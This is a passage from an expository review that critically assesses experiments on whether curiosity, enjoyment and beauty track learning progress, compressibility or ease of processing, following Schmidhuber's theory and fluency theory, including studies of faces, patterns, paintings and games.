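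Curiosity still strongly influenced what people did. In the second experiment, those with a choice pursued the answer to 83% of the questions they had rated 7 and only 5% of those they had rated 1. Liquin suggests that people feel curious about what they would learn from the answer, and consider the cost only when they decide whether to pursue it. Trivia questions involve no gradual learning, so cost might still affect curiosity when that cost comes from the difficulty of the subject. But for these questions, a researcher who inferred curiosity from choices alone would have wrongly concluded that people were less curious about the higher-cost answers.

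### Do people enjoy it?

The largest test of Schmidhuber's claim about fun is *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025), which analyzed about 260,000 player-made levels from a puzzle game, a racing game and Super Mario Maker, along with nearly 1.8 million votes. In all three games, players preferred levels of intermediate difficulty, where a player would probably learn the most. However, several other theories predict the same preference, and the researchers had no record of any individual's learning. In the puzzle game, players rated the difficulty themselves, and may simply call the levels they enjoy "medium". The Super Mario Maker data are better in this respect because the researchers calculated difficulty from how many players finished each level. Those players also liked very easy levels, which the theory does not predict.

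Brändle and colleagues followed this up with two experiments. In the first, 98 people spent ten minutes guessing the numbers various machines would produce, and could move on to another machine after three guesses. The pay was the same whatever they did, so the researchers took the number of guesses at each machine as a sign of enjoyment. In the second, 44 people uncovered numbers on grids, some smooth and predictable and others rough.

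In both experiments, people stayed longest at an intermediate level, as predicted, but not at the level where the researchers' simulated learner kept improving longest. The simulated learner improved longest on machines whose numbers had a variance of 10 or 100, while people preferred a variance of 1, where they could nearly always guess within a few points. On the grids, too, people preferred smoother patterns than the simulation predicted. The simulated peak for the machines moves if the learner starts with different expectations, so a defender of the learning-progress account could adjust it to fit. A simpler explanation is that people like being right. They also stayed longer on grids with higher numbers, although the points were worth nothing.

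Super Mario players preferred levels about as hard as the label had led them to expect. Brändle and colleagues point out that this conflicts with theories in which fun is greatest when people reduce their errors faster than expected, such as the one Van de Cruys and colleagues apply to art. Under those theories, a level that turned out easier than its label should have been more fun than one that matched it.

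Brändle and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In Geana and colleagues' 2016 experiment, people guessed numbers from a machine and regularly reported how bored they were. They were least bored when the numbers clustered around a value they could learn, and more bored when the numbers were completely predictable or completely random. In Cutting and colleagues' 2023 experiment, software adjusted a game's difficulty in a way that suppressed learning progress, and the balance between difficulty and skill was then unrelated to enjoyment. Brändle and colleagues take this as support for learning progress, but the same result would appear if neither progress nor balance strongly affected enjoyment.

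In *Intrinsic Reward Modulates Word Learning in Both Oral and Written Contexts* (2026), people worked out the meanings of new words from context and rated their enjoyment. They gave higher ratings for words they went on to remember the next day, whether they had read the words, heard them or both. The study measured whether people learned each word, not how fast they improved, so the pleasure could have come from success rather than progress.

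### The experiment Schmidhuber proposed

Researchers have run the first half of Schmidhuber's experiment, the guessing game with hidden rules, several times, but these studies mostly lack the second half, the ratings of enjoyment along the way. Geana and colleagues came closest, but they compared types of machine, not the moments when a given person was learning faster or slower. In 2022, Poli and colleagues asked their students only which character they had liked most and least. Their favorite had intermediate noise and movement, but they had also improved at guessing the one that moved often, so progress alone doesn't explain the choice.

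In the 2024 study of 70 adults, the researchers asked when people became bored. By the end of the second of three rounds, 44 were bored, and the researchers discarded the data from those players' later rounds because they wanted to study motivated exploration. Those data would have been some of the most useful for testing Schmidhuber's theory, since he predicts that boredom sets in when progress stops. He also proposed recording brain activity to locate the source of the reward, but Poli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew whether learning progress activates the brain's reward circuits.

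His first question, whether enjoyment is strongest when predictions improve fastest, therefore remains open. His second question was whether enjoyment vanishes once predictions stop improving. People's choices give some reason to doubt that it does. In Ten and colleagues' study, participants who were under no pressure spent the most time on the easiest family, where they had little left to learn once they had found the rule. However, they were not asked during the game whether they were enjoying it.

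Ten and colleagues' game could answer both questions if players also rated their enjoyment every few guesses. The most informative comparison would be between a player who is improving from 50% to 70% correct and one who has been at 95% for some time. The first should report more enjoyment if people enjoy progress, and the second should if they enjoy success.

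## Are things that are easy to process judged more beautiful?

According to fluency theory, people can go on enjoying something without learning anything more from it, as long as they process it easily. Reber and colleagues define beauty as a pleasure that people feel without reasoning and experience as a quality of the object. Like Schmidhuber, they leave out bodily pleasures, such as a cold drink on a hot day. Artistic value is separate, because a painting can be important without being pleasant to look at. Most of the evidence comes from mild reactions to simple shapes, drawings and faces, and participants usually rated how much they liked them rather than how beautiful they found them.

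### Making the same picture easier to process

A symmetrical pattern differs from an asymmetrical one in many ways, so people may prefer it for reasons other than ease of processing. Better experiments make a picture easier to process without changing it. In a 1998 experiment described by Reber and colleagues, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, an outline appeared too briefly for them to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognized the object faster and liked the picture more. In a 2003 experiment that used words instead of outlines, people liked pictures most after reading a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock) and least after an unrelated one ("snow" before a desk).

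Reber and Schwarz (2001) varied the contrast between a circle and its background and how long people saw it. Higher contrast made the circles more attractive when people saw them briefly, but made no difference when they had ten seconds. If people liked strong contrast for its own sake, they should still have preferred it after ten seconds. The result supports fluency theory, but suggests that perceptual ease matters mainly at first glance. Museum visitors look at an artwork for about 27 seconds on average, longer than the ten seconds in this experiment, according to a study cited in *Examining Complexity across Domains* (Marin and Leder, 2013).

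Symmetric patterns can be used to test the effect of ease of processing separately from the amount of information. People notice symmetry fastest when the mirror line is vertical and slowest when it is diagonal. When Palmer (1991) showed people the same dot patterns with the mirror line at different angles, they rated the vertical versions highest and the diagonal versions lowest. A measure that counts only the information in the pattern gives every version the same value. A measure based on what the observer knows might give them different values, because someone who has spent a lifetime looking at faces may have a shorter code for vertical symmetry.

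Ease of processing affects more than judgments of beauty. Yoo and colleagues report that people judge statements to be truer when they have heard them before or can read them more easily, and buy more of a stock when its ticker symbol is easy to pronounce. Ease seems to produce a general positive reaction, so a formula for ease would not distinguish a beautiful object from a merely familiar or believable one.

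### Repetition and typical examples

People often come to like a neutral face, word or melody more after meeting it several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Reber and colleagues attribute this to ease of processing, since people process familiar things faster. In a 1998 study by Van den Bergh and Vrana, liking rose over the first nine exposures. By the 27th, it had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice and fallen if it was obvious. Fluency theorists can explain the difference by arguing that people who realize they have seen a picture many times attribute the ease to the repetition and not to the picture.

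Another finding fits compression progress better. Repetition increases liking more reliably for complex pictures than for simple ones, although simple pictures are easier to process. This makes sense if people enjoy learning, because a complex picture leaves them more to discover on later viewings. To explain this, fluency theorists have to add that people expect simple pictures to be easy, and that ease gives more pleasure when it is unexpected.

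People also like new things more when they follow a familiar pattern. In a 1983 experiment by Gordon and Holyoak, participants studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They then liked new strings that followed the rules more than new strings that broke them. Other researchers found the same preference with sequences of tones, and found that people identify rule-following strings faster. Participants had learned a pattern, not just particular examples, so the findings support Schmidhuber's idea that an observer finds something more beautiful when it can be described briefly using what the observer already knows.

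People also tend to prefer prototypes, which are easy to process. Participants in one experiment studied random-looking dot patterns that were all variations on a single pattern they were not shown. Later they preferred this unseen prototype to other new patterns, and many wrongly remembered having seen it. People also prefer typical faces. Some biologists think this preference evolved because an average face is a sign of health, but several studies found no link between the two, and people also prefer average-looking dogs, birds and watches, which they have no reason to assess as mates. Ease of processing explains all these preferences, but it explains experts' preferences less well. In a 1990 study, musical novices preferred typical chord progressions but experts did not, though experts presumably process them at least as easily.

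A computer simulation produced results consistent with these experiments. In *Prioritizing Compression Explains Human Perceptual Preferences*, López, Shi and Triesch gave an artificial learner a bias towards inputs that helped compression. The learner developed sensory preferences common among humans, across several senses, but developed unusual ones when its early experiences were unusual.

### Why would ease feel good?

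Reber and colleagues attribute the pleasure of easy processing to successful recognition and the safety of familiar things. They reject the alternative that ease merely excites people, who then give a stronger answer to any question. To test this alternative, researchers asked some people how pretty a set of circles was and others how ugly. Clearer circles were rated prettier and less ugly, whereas excitement alone should have raised both ratings. Because circles are neutral, this result does not rule out that ease amplifies whatever feeling a picture's content already evokes. In that case, a clear picture of a wound would be more unpleasant than a blurred one.

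Easily processed pictures increased activity in people's smiling muscles within three seconds, before they gave any rating, while their frowning muscles did not respond differently. In another experiment, researchers played strange music while participants saw words followed by pictures. Participants who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the pictures that followed related words, but those who were told that it might affect their feelings did not. People therefore seem to judge pictures by the good feeling that ease produces, not by the ease itself, and to disregard that feeling if they think it comes from something else, so two people could find a picture equally easy to process and still rate it differently.

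Things may please us more when they are surprisingly easy to process, which Yoo and colleagues describe as relative fluency. A chaotic-looking Jackson Pollock painting, for example, might please viewers because it is easier to process than they expected.

Ease might also feel good because it saves energy. Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025) tested this idea in *Less is more*, using 4,914 images of objects and scenes. About 50 people rated how much they enjoyed looking at each image, from one to five. According to the University of Toronto's *How energy efficiency in the brain shapes our aesthetic preferences*, the researchers estimated the energy needed to see an image from the number of active units in artificial neural networks. They also estimated the energy used by people's visual systems from brain scans of only four people. On both measures, people tended to enjoy images more if seeing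 them took less energy.

This supports fluency theory with a physical measure of effort, but low effort can't be the whole explanation, because a blank screen would take the least effort to process. The researchers suggest that people prefer something between too little stimulation and too much effort. They also asked for quick reactions, so the ratings capture first impressions and not the pleasure of thinking about a picture. The effort of processing an image also differs from its description length, since a network could use many active units to represent an image that a short program could generate, such as a detailed fractal.

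### A coding score for 597 faces

López and Triesch ran the most direct recent test of whether compressible things look beautiful. They trained variational autoencoders, neural networks that turn a picture of a face into a code of 128 numbers and then rebuild the picture from that code. The training pictures came from four large collections, each with about 18,000 to 163,000 usable faces, and included no information about attractiveness. For each collection, they trained three networks from different random starting points. Without further training, the networks then encoded 597 new faces with neutral expressions. About 25 people had rated the attractiveness of each face from 1 to 7.

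The score depends on the sum of the reconstruction error and the code length, and a lower sum means a better score. The reconstruction error is proportional to the squared differences between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt picture. The code length measures how far the code departs from the distribution the network starts with before processing a face. The network gives each number in the code as a range, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that number takes (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) / (2 ln 2) bits. A number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 takes 0 bits, because it provides no information about the face. A number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 takes about 3.3 bits. If a face has a scar, the network can record it, which increases the code length, or leave it out, which increases the error.

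The table compares this score with other predictors of attractiveness. Its last column converts correlations to pairs using the method introduced earlier. López and Triesch compared each face only with others of the same sex and ethnic group.

| Predictor | Correlation with attractiveness | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.25 to 0.31 | 58 to 60% |
| Closeness to the average face shape | 0.27 | 59% |
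| Measurements of the face, weighted to fit ratings | 0.51 | 67% |
| The network's code, weighted to fit ratings | 0.53 | 68% |
| Social and emotional judgments, weighted to fit ratings | 0.70 | 75% |

The correlation between compressibility and attractiveness is real but weak. It was positive for every network in every demographic group, but ranged from 0.17 for Latino women to 0.43 for Latino men. López and Triesch suspect that imbalances in the data explain this variation, but it means that the same formula would predict attractiveness much better for some groups than for others. Random noise in the ratings can't explain why the correlation is weak, because even if two raters' scores correlated at only 0.3, a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.96 with the average of 25 raters' scores.

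The neural networks also added little to a much older idea. Comparing a face's outline with the average outline for its group worked about as well as the full coding score. So did reconstruction error alone, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.30.

López and Triesch put more weight on a geometric result. They plotted each face by its reconstruction error and its coding cost and found the direction in which attractiveness rose fastest. It was 4 to 25 degrees from the direction in which the coding score improved fastest. If attractiveness rises as error and cost fall, though, both directions must lie in the same quarter circle, and two directions picked at random from a quarter circle are 30 degrees apart on average. The agreement is closer than chance, but less striking than the small angles alone suggest.

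The networks' codes contained information about attractiveness that their coding scores left out. López and Triesch used the ratings of some of the faces to find the direction within the 128-number code that best predicted attractiveness, then tested it on the remaining faces. The correlation rose to 0.53. A direction found in one network worked almost as well in a network trained on a different collection, with a correlation of 0.52. However, the researchers needed human ratings to find these directions, and a developer would hope to do without such ratings.

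The correlation of 0.70 came from judgments of how trustworthy, happy, feminine or threatening each face seemed. Trustworthiness alone correlated at 0.56 with attractiveness but at only 0.21 with the coding score. This suggests that people respond to what a face seems to show about the person, which a network trained only to reproduce pictures is unlikely to represent. However, the same people gave the social judgments and the attractiveness ratings. Someone who finds a face attractive may rate it as more trustworthy for that reason, so the 0.70 probably overstates how much social impressions contribute to attractiveness.

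López and Triesch tested only the part of Schmidhuber's theory that concerns beauty. Their networks learned nothing from the 597 faces, so the study did not test whether a face becomes more interesting as an observer learns to encode it.

### How complex should a picture be?

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1971 that liking for a picture rises with its complexity and then falls. He thought that complex pictures arouse people more and that moderate arousal is the most rewarding. Some later studies found this inverted U, but in others liking rose steadily with complexity, fell steadily or barely changed.

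Nadal, Munar and colleagues (2010) looked for the reason in *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation*. They had 240 people rate the complexity of 800 images, selected 120 that ranged from simple to complex, and had 94 other people rate the beauty of those from 1 to 5. Complexity made little difference for artworks. From the lowest level of complexity to the highest, the average beauty rating rose from 2.67 to 2.94 for abstract art and from 3.40 to 3.53 for representational art. It rose much more, from 2.11 to 3.55, for photographs and illustrations that were not art. But the simple ones showed things like a pencil or some bananas, while most of the complex ones showed landscapes, so people may have preferred the landscapes for their subject rather than their complexity. The artworks also included no very plain pictures, so the study could not show whether people dislike those.

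The participants then rated the images on seven aspects of complexity, which fell into three groups. Beauty ratings rose with the number and variety of elements and were highest for the most organized images. Moderately asymmetrical images were rated more beautiful than very symmetrical or very asymmetrical ones. Nadal and colleagues checked whether these differences could explain why 15 earlier studies disagreed. Five of the six studies that varied the elements found that beauty rose with complexity. Four of the five that varied organization found a fall or a U-shaped curve, and three of the four that varied symmetry found Berlyne's inverted U. The researchers sorted the studies after the fact, but the pattern is strong for so few studies.

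Adding a tree to a drawing makes its description longer, and so does scrambling the lines already there. If people like the first change and dislike the second, a formula that relies only on the description's total length in bits can't predict both responses. Marin and Leder found a similar problem with file size. Compressed files tended to be larger for scenes and music that people considered more complex, but whether people found complex material more or less pleasant depended on the type of material and the raters' sex.

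Averaging the ratings of people with different tastes can also produce a curve that fits none of them. Suppose two groups rate five pictures, from simple to complex. One group gives them 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the other gives them 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The averages are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 3, an inverted U, although neither group likes the middle picture best. Van Geert and Wagemans (2018), in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, report that some people like fractal patterns of intermediate complexity best, while others like either the most or the least complex ones. Van Geert and Wagemans cite a 2016 study by Güçlütürk and colleagues as evidence that the effect of complexity varies from person to person. Other researchers cite the same study as support for the inverted U, and both can be right because the average can follow an inverted U even when many individuals don't.

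Results also depend on which pictures people rate. Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetics without Semantics*, point out that most large collections of rated images come from websites where people show off their best photographs. In the best-known collection, with about 250,000 images, most average scores lie between 4.5 and 6.5 out of 10. If a collection contains few simple, ugly pictures, a researcher may see only the falling half of an inverted U and conclude that people dislike complexity. To fill the gap, Parraga and colleagues collected 10,426 pictures of natural scenes, including some they had deliberately made ugly, and had 100 people rate each one. Adding ugly pictures to a collection of mostly beautiful ones could change or even reverse the relationship between a visual feature and beauty.

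### Order and complexity in artificial patterns

Researchers can avoid the problem of bananas and landscapes by using patterns that depict nothing. In *Relating Objective Complexity, Subjective Complexity, and Beauty in Binary Pixel Patterns*, Nath, Brändle and colleagues (2024) generated black-and-white patterns with simple rules that set each pixel according to its neighbors, and 80 people rated their complexity and beauty. Two measures together, the local arrangement of pixels and the number of separate components, explained 47% of the variance in complexity ratings on test data. People's own complexity ratings, combined with measures of disorder, explained 65% of the variance in beauty ratings. People rated patterns as more beautiful when they found them complex, but less so if the patterns were also disordered.

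An explained variance of 65% is far above the 6 to 10% that the coding score achieved for faces, but the comparison is unfair to the coding score, which López and Triesch calculated without human judgments. Nath and colleagues needed people to say how complex each pattern looked. These impressions predicted beauty better than computed measures of complexity did alone, so a developer who used only the computed measures would lose some accuracy.

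Krpan and van Tilburg (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *The Aesthetic Quality Model*, using grids of 36 squares, 12 of them black. In their first study, 193 people rated 45 patterns. The researchers measured complexity by counting the corners of the black shapes, and randomness by checking whether a few regular waves could account for most of the pattern. Orderly patterns were rated more beautiful when they had more corners, but in random patterns the number of corners made no difference. This model fitted the ratings better than an inverted U did.

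For a second study, they had a computer generate 40 patterns, ten for each combination of high or low complexity and high or low randomness. They used ratings from 168 people to rank the patterns by beauty for each person. Among complex patterns, the orderly ones ranked 4.2 places higher on average than the random ones. Among simple patterns, the difference was 0.7 places, which could be due to chance.

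Krpan and van Tilburg attribute this to people's beliefs about the maker. Complex, orderly patterns look as though they took skill and creativity, and complexity no longer predicted beauty once the researchers accounted for ratings of these qualities. In a third study, they told some participants that a graphic designer had made the random patterns to be creative and that a computer had made the orderly ones to be unimaginative. Others heard the reverse or no story. The orderly patterns' lead in beauty was about 2 places smaller with the first story than with its reverse, and about 1.5 places smaller than with no story, though the evidence for the second difference was weak. Beliefs about the maker can thus change how beautiful people find the same pattern. This strengthens the suspicion that people who liked Schmidhuber's drawings more after understanding the algorithm were partly admiring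 his cleverness.

*Beauty and structural complexity* (Lakhal, Darmon and colleagues, 2019) directly tested how compressed file size relates to preference. It used two series of six images. One ran from smooth, cloudlike shapes to television static, and the other from mostly large black squares to mostly tiny ones. About 350 unpaid volunteers saw pairs of images from the same series and picked the one they preferred. The table gives each image's compressed file size as a share of its uncompressed size.

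| Series | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds to static | 4.5% | 7.4% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 41% |
| Large to tiny squares | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 9.5% | 16% |

In both series, people preferred images 4 and 5, which fits an inverted U. But there is no single best file size. The image with a file size of about 4.5% is one of the favorites among the squares but the plainest of the clouds. File size also doesn't distinguish a favorite from pure noise, since in the cloud series image 5, a favorite, and image 6, pure noise, compress almost equally well.

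The researchers repeated the survey twice, with about 700 paid participants in all. The first attempt gave noisy results, perhaps because some people clicked at random. In the second, they asked people to guess which image most others would prefer and warned that anyone whose answers were too far from the average would not be paid. These results agreed better with the volunteers' results, but the participants were guessing other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

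Lakhal and colleagues then proposed a better measure, called structural complexity. They divided each picture into blocks, made each block black, white or gray according to its mix of pixels, and compressed the result. Static turns into an almost even gray and compresses to very little, while larger shapes survive. They compare this to cream mixing into coffee, where disorder keeps growing but the visible swirls appear and then vanish. The new measure peaked at the same images as people's preferences. However, a good match was likely because the researchers had four adjustable numbers for six images. They adjusted the block size and the gray threshold separately for each series, then stretched and shifted the curve to match the ratings.

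The idea behind it still helps reconcile Berlyne's curve with compression progress, which should be greatest somewhere between a plain image and static. But none of these pattern studies measured what viewers learned, and the same curve could appear because people like visible structure whether or not they learn from it.

### Difficult art

Many people admire art that is hard to take in, which the original fluency theory cannot easily explain. More ambiguous cubist paintings tend to be less pleasant, as the theory predicts, but people still visit museums to see them. Some studies link liking to ease of processing, while others link it to features that make a design hard to process. Graf and Landwehr start from this conflict and trace pleasure and interest to two stages of processing. In their account, people first react quickly and automatically, and ease gives them pleasure. They then make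 a deliberate effort to understand more, which makes the picture interesting if it succeeds.

A cubist portrait might therefore be unpleasant at first sight but interesting a minute later, while a pretty postcard might please at once and then bore. In this model, pleasure depends on how easy something is to process, much like Schmidhuber's beauty, and interest depends on a reduction in difficulty, much like compression progress. The model may also explain why ease has such a strong effect in the experiments with brief glimpses and quick ratings, which give people little chance to reach the second stage.

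However, a researcher who assumes two routes to liking can explain a preference for an easy picture by pleasure and a preference for a difficult one by interest. To avoid fitting the explanation to the result afterwards, experimenters would have to measure how difficult each viewer finds each picture at first sight and again after a minute, and ask about pleasure and interest separately both times. If there are two routes, early difficulty should reduce pleasure, and interest should increase only among viewers who come to find the picture less difficult.

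Yoo and colleagues doubt that people always want to resolve the difficulty. Someone looking at a puzzling painting by René Magritte may enjoy remaining puzzled. People also care about a picture's message. A communist may like a skillful painting that glorifies communism, and someone devoted to family life may like Monet's picture of his wife with a child. Expectations also affect how easily people process an object. A snow shovel like the one Marcel Duchamp exhibited as art may be harder to make sense of in a museum than in a garage. These additions make the theory more realistic but harder to turn into a formula, because a developer would need to know what a viewer expects and wants from a picture before predicting whether ease will make the viewer like it more.

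## Does learning about an image change how beautiful it seems?

If people enjoy learning, their liking for a picture should shift with what they have learned about it. Showing someone the same picture twice can reveal this shift because only the viewer changes between viewings. Most studies of ease and complexity compare different pictures, so they can't detect it.

### Ease now and ease later

Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, combine fluency and learning in one formula. They assume that people need to predict what they will see and hear, and that pleasure signals progress towards this goal. In a talk with the same title, Brielmann and Dayan (2021) listed conflicting findings. People like what is easy to process but get bored with it. They also like learning, yet choose to experience the same things over and over.

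In the model, an observer has a probability distribution over the features of things they might see, such as how warm a painting's colors are. In the simplest version this is a bell curve with its center at μ. When the observer sees a picture with the feature value s, the immediate ease is

r = log p(s | μ)

This is the picture's surprisal with a minus sign, so it corresponds to Schmidhuber's beauty, B. The observer then learns from the picture, and the center of the curve moves part of the way towards it:

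new μ = μ + α(s − μ)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The move leaves the observer better or worse prepared for the pictures they expect to see in the long run. Brielmann and Dayan call this preparedness V and define it as a constant minus the divergence between the long-run distribution and the observer's current one. V is therefore the average ease of future pictures. The aesthetic value of the picture is a weighted sum of the ease and the change in V:

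A = w₁ × r + w₂ × ΔV

ΔV closely resembles compression progress, because it is the number of bits the observer will save on an average future picture. But Schmidhuber counts the bits saved on data the observer already has. In Brielmann and Dayan's model, learning can reduce a picture's value if it tunes the observer to something they will hardly ever see again.

Suppose someone used to cool-colored paintings moves to a city whose museums show warm ones. On a warmth scale from 0 to 10, their expectations center on 4, but most of the paintings they will see are around 6. Both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25. The table shows what happens when they see the same painting, with a warmth of 6, four times. Values are in bits and rounded, and an ease of 0 means the painting is exactly as expected.

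| Viewing | Center of expectations | Ease | Gain for the future | Value if both count equally | Value if the gain counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −2.9 | 1.3 | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −1.6 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the viewer likes the painting more each time, as in the mere exposure effect. If the gain counts triple, they like it less each time, as people do when they get bored. One model for both effects is useful only if researchers fix the weights before they see the ratings. They also have to know what each person expects to see in the long run, which nobody can observe directly, so a modeler could explain almost any preference by assuming that the person expects many more pictures of that kind.

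The first tests left much of this freedom in place. Brielmann and Dayan (2021) report in *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value* that a simple version of the model reproduces known effects of exposure, complexity and symmetry. One of the data sets consisted of average beauty ratings from a 2009 experiment by Tinio and Leder, who had made people very familiar with certain patterns. A model with several adjustable numbers can easily fit a handful of averages. Starr (2023) adds in *Aesthetic experience models human learning* that the model covers only sensory pleasures. It leaves out the theme of a painting and much of what people enjoy in a novel, such as its plot and characters.

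### Fifty-five dogs

Predicting one person's rating of each picture is a harder test. In *Modelling individual aesthetic judgements over time*, Brielmann, Berentelg and Dayan (2024) asked 59 people how much they liked 55 images of dogs, made by blending pictures with a morphing program. They represented each image by the features an image-recognition network extracts from it. The model's values had a median correlation of 0.65 with people's ratings, which corresponds to putting about 73% of random pairs of images in the right order. Predictions from the group's average ratings had a median correlation of 0.01.

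The second number shows that these people had almost no shared taste in dogs. A formula that gives each image the same score for every viewer would have failed completely, so whatever the model captured was specific to each person. The group average is also a very weak baseline, since only the model could draw on each person's own ratings.

The correlation of 0.65 would be excellent for ratings the researchers had held back from fitting, but it would mean little for ratings they had used to fit the model. Even a simple linear model with twenty numbers adjusted for each person would typically reach about 0.61 when fitted to 55 random ratings.

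The order of the images provides a better test of learning. On average, the model explained 17% more of the variance when it received the images in the order people had seen them than in random orders. The model's flexibility can't explain this difference if the researchers refitted it to every random order, since it was equally flexible each time. But if they fitted it only to the true order, the comparison favored that order. The size of the effect is also unclear. A correlation of 0.65 means the model explained 42% of the variance, so the figure for random orders would be about 36% if the 17% is relative, or 25% if it is in percentage points.

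Order can matter for reasons other than learning. People might judge each dog by comparison with the last one, or get tired of dogs. Pombo and colleagues found that order affected beauty ratings when the images were similar but not when they were diverse. They consider Brielmann and Dayan's model a possible explanation, and it fits, because seeing one dog changes what a viewer expects of the next dog but hardly changes what they expect of a landscape. The dog images were therefore a favorable case for the model, and its learning term would probably add much less for someone scrolling through varied pictures.

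### Does the learning come first?

Experimenters can also teach people something and see whether their taste changes. In *Testing a Learning Theory of Aesthetic Appeal Using Category Learning*, Vessel, Frankel and colleagues (2025) expect people to most like pictures at the edge of what they know, which are familiar enough to relate to but still promise something new. To find that edge, they used a neural network to arrange paintings by how similar they would look to people, and picked two painters whose works lay next to each other, Henri Martin and Alfred Sisley. They then divided both painters' works into two regions.

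Twelve people trained on one region and twelve on the other. They saw 360 pairs of paintings, one by each painter, with the names underneath. On another day, they judged 80 paintings, some of them new. They named the right painter for 82% of the paintings from their training, 76.5% of new ones from the same region and 72.7% of those from the other. The training also changed how the paintings looked to them. They found new paintings just outside their own region more unique than those further away.

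Liking correlated with uniqueness at 0.33 and with familiarity at 0.15. This fits the idea that people most like paintings at the edge of the trained region, which should seem both somewhat familiar and somewhat unique. But people may have found certain paintings unique and appealing before any training, and Vessel and colleagues do not report whether liking peaked at the edge as uniqueness did. Because every painting lay inside the trained region for half the participants and outside it for the other half, the researchers could run a much stronger test by comparing how much the two groups liked the same painting. With 12 people in each group, they would probably need more participants to detect a modest difference.

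They are also training neural networks on the same paintings as the participants, to model what each person has learned. Networks that learned how far each painting lay from the boundary between the two painters behaved more like people than networks that learned only the names. If this works, researchers could calculate how much a painting would teach a particular viewer, which file size and other fixed measures don't capture.

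Liking may also lead to learning. Sarasso, Perna and colleagues (2021), in *Memorisation and implicit perceptual learning are enhanced for preferred musical intervals*, played 60 people major and diminished chords, one note at a time. The participants sang each chord back, rated its beauty and later tried to recognize it among chords they had not heard. They were right 57% of the time for the type they preferred and 51% for the other (guessing would give 50%). Major chords were no easier to remember than diminished ones, so the difference depended on the listener's taste. In a second experiment, the brain responses of 22 people suggested that they also picked up regularities better with intervals they found more beautiful. The simplest explanation is that people pay more attention to sounds they like. A researcher who only correlated liking with learning would find the pattern Schmidhuber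 predicts, even if learning gave no pleasure.

### Sudden recognition

Muth and Carbon found in 2013 that people's liking for a two-tone image made of black and white blotches jumps when they recognize the object in it. *The stream of experience when watching artistic movies* calls this effect the "Aesthetic Aha". The image hasn't changed, so its properties can't explain the jump.

However, recognition changes several things at once. The viewer has found a shorter description of the image, will process it more easily from now on, and sees a dog, which they may simply prefer to blotches. Pleasure from the discovery should fade quickly, whereas pleasure from ease should last as long as the dog remains easy to see, so researchers would have to keep measuring pleasure after recognition to tell these two pleasures apart.

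They also have to separate reports of insight from reports of pleasure. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, the researchers told participants that an Aha experience is sudden and comes with strong certainty and strong positive emotion, but asked about suddenness and emotion separately.

Results for paintings are less clear than for two-tone images. In *Ecological Art Experience*, people who had an Aha in front of a painting by Mark Rothko gave it significantly higher ratings on every scale except liking. For Jackson Pollock's paintings, only interest rose significantly. These results fit Schmidhuber's theory, which ties progress to interest, better than the claim that insight makes art more pleasing. But these paintings contain no hidden object to recognize, so it is hard to know what people discovered when they reported an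 Aha.

### Writing your own interpretation

In *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty*, Duan, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave people time to make sense of real paintings. In their first experiment, 519 people without art training rated eight paintings, did one of four tasks, and rated the paintings again. One group wrote down what they thought each painting meant, a second read a short expert interpretation, a third saw each painting nine times for one second each time, and a control group looked at the paintings while writing about something unrelated.

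Writing an interpretation increased liking by 0.51 points more than reading an expert's, on a seven-point scale, and by 0.89 points more than the control task. The results for beauty were similar, at 0.47 and 0.86 points. Repeated viewing did no better than the control task. These are large effects for a task that takes a few minutes, and the advantage over reading suggests that people gain more from finding a meaning themselves than from being told one.

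Duan and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced uncertainty. Writing did reduce uncertainty about the most ambiguous paintings much more than the other tasks did. But for the least ambiguous paintings, it reduced uncertainty no more than the other tasks did, and liking still rose about as much as it did for the other paintings. In the researchers' own analysis, reduced uncertainty accounts for only about a third of the gain in beauty over the control group. People may also have liked the paintings more because they had put effort into them or connected them with their own lives.

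In the second experiment, 239 people either guessed what the artist had meant or wrote down their own associations. Guessing the artist's intention increased liking more for paintings of low or moderate uncertainty, while writing personal associations increased it more for the most uncertain ones. In the third, 369 people read one, three or five interpretations of each painting. Those who read five liked the paintings 0.94 points more than those who read one, and also felt more certain about them. Duan and colleagues use "certainty" to mean confidence that a painting makes sense at all, which can rise even when there are more interpretations to choose from. That confidence may be closer to what viewers care about, but it differs from description length, because five interpretations of a painting don't necessarily help anyone encode it in fewer bits.

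### Thirty seconds with a beautiful picture

If pleasure depends on learning, it should vary with how long someone looks. Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017), in *Beauty at a glance*, asked 21 people to bring pictures they found "movingly beautiful". The participants looked at these pictures, other pleasant photographs and pictures of IKEA furniture for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds, and sucked candy for the same lengths of time. They reported their pleasure continuously by spreading two fingers on a tablet, and continued for at least a minute afterwards. At the end of each trial, they said whether they had felt beauty.

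Pleasure rose within a few seconds, stayed steady until the picture disappeared, and then faded slowly. It was as high after one second of viewing as after 30. Beauty ratings barely increased with viewing time (a correlation of 0.10) but correlated at 0.60 with the level of pleasure.

A defender of learning accounts could argue that longer viewing brought no more pleasure because people learn most of what a picture has to offer in the first second or two. In the one-second trials, pleasure peaked after the picture had disappeared, so people may have kept exploring it in memory.

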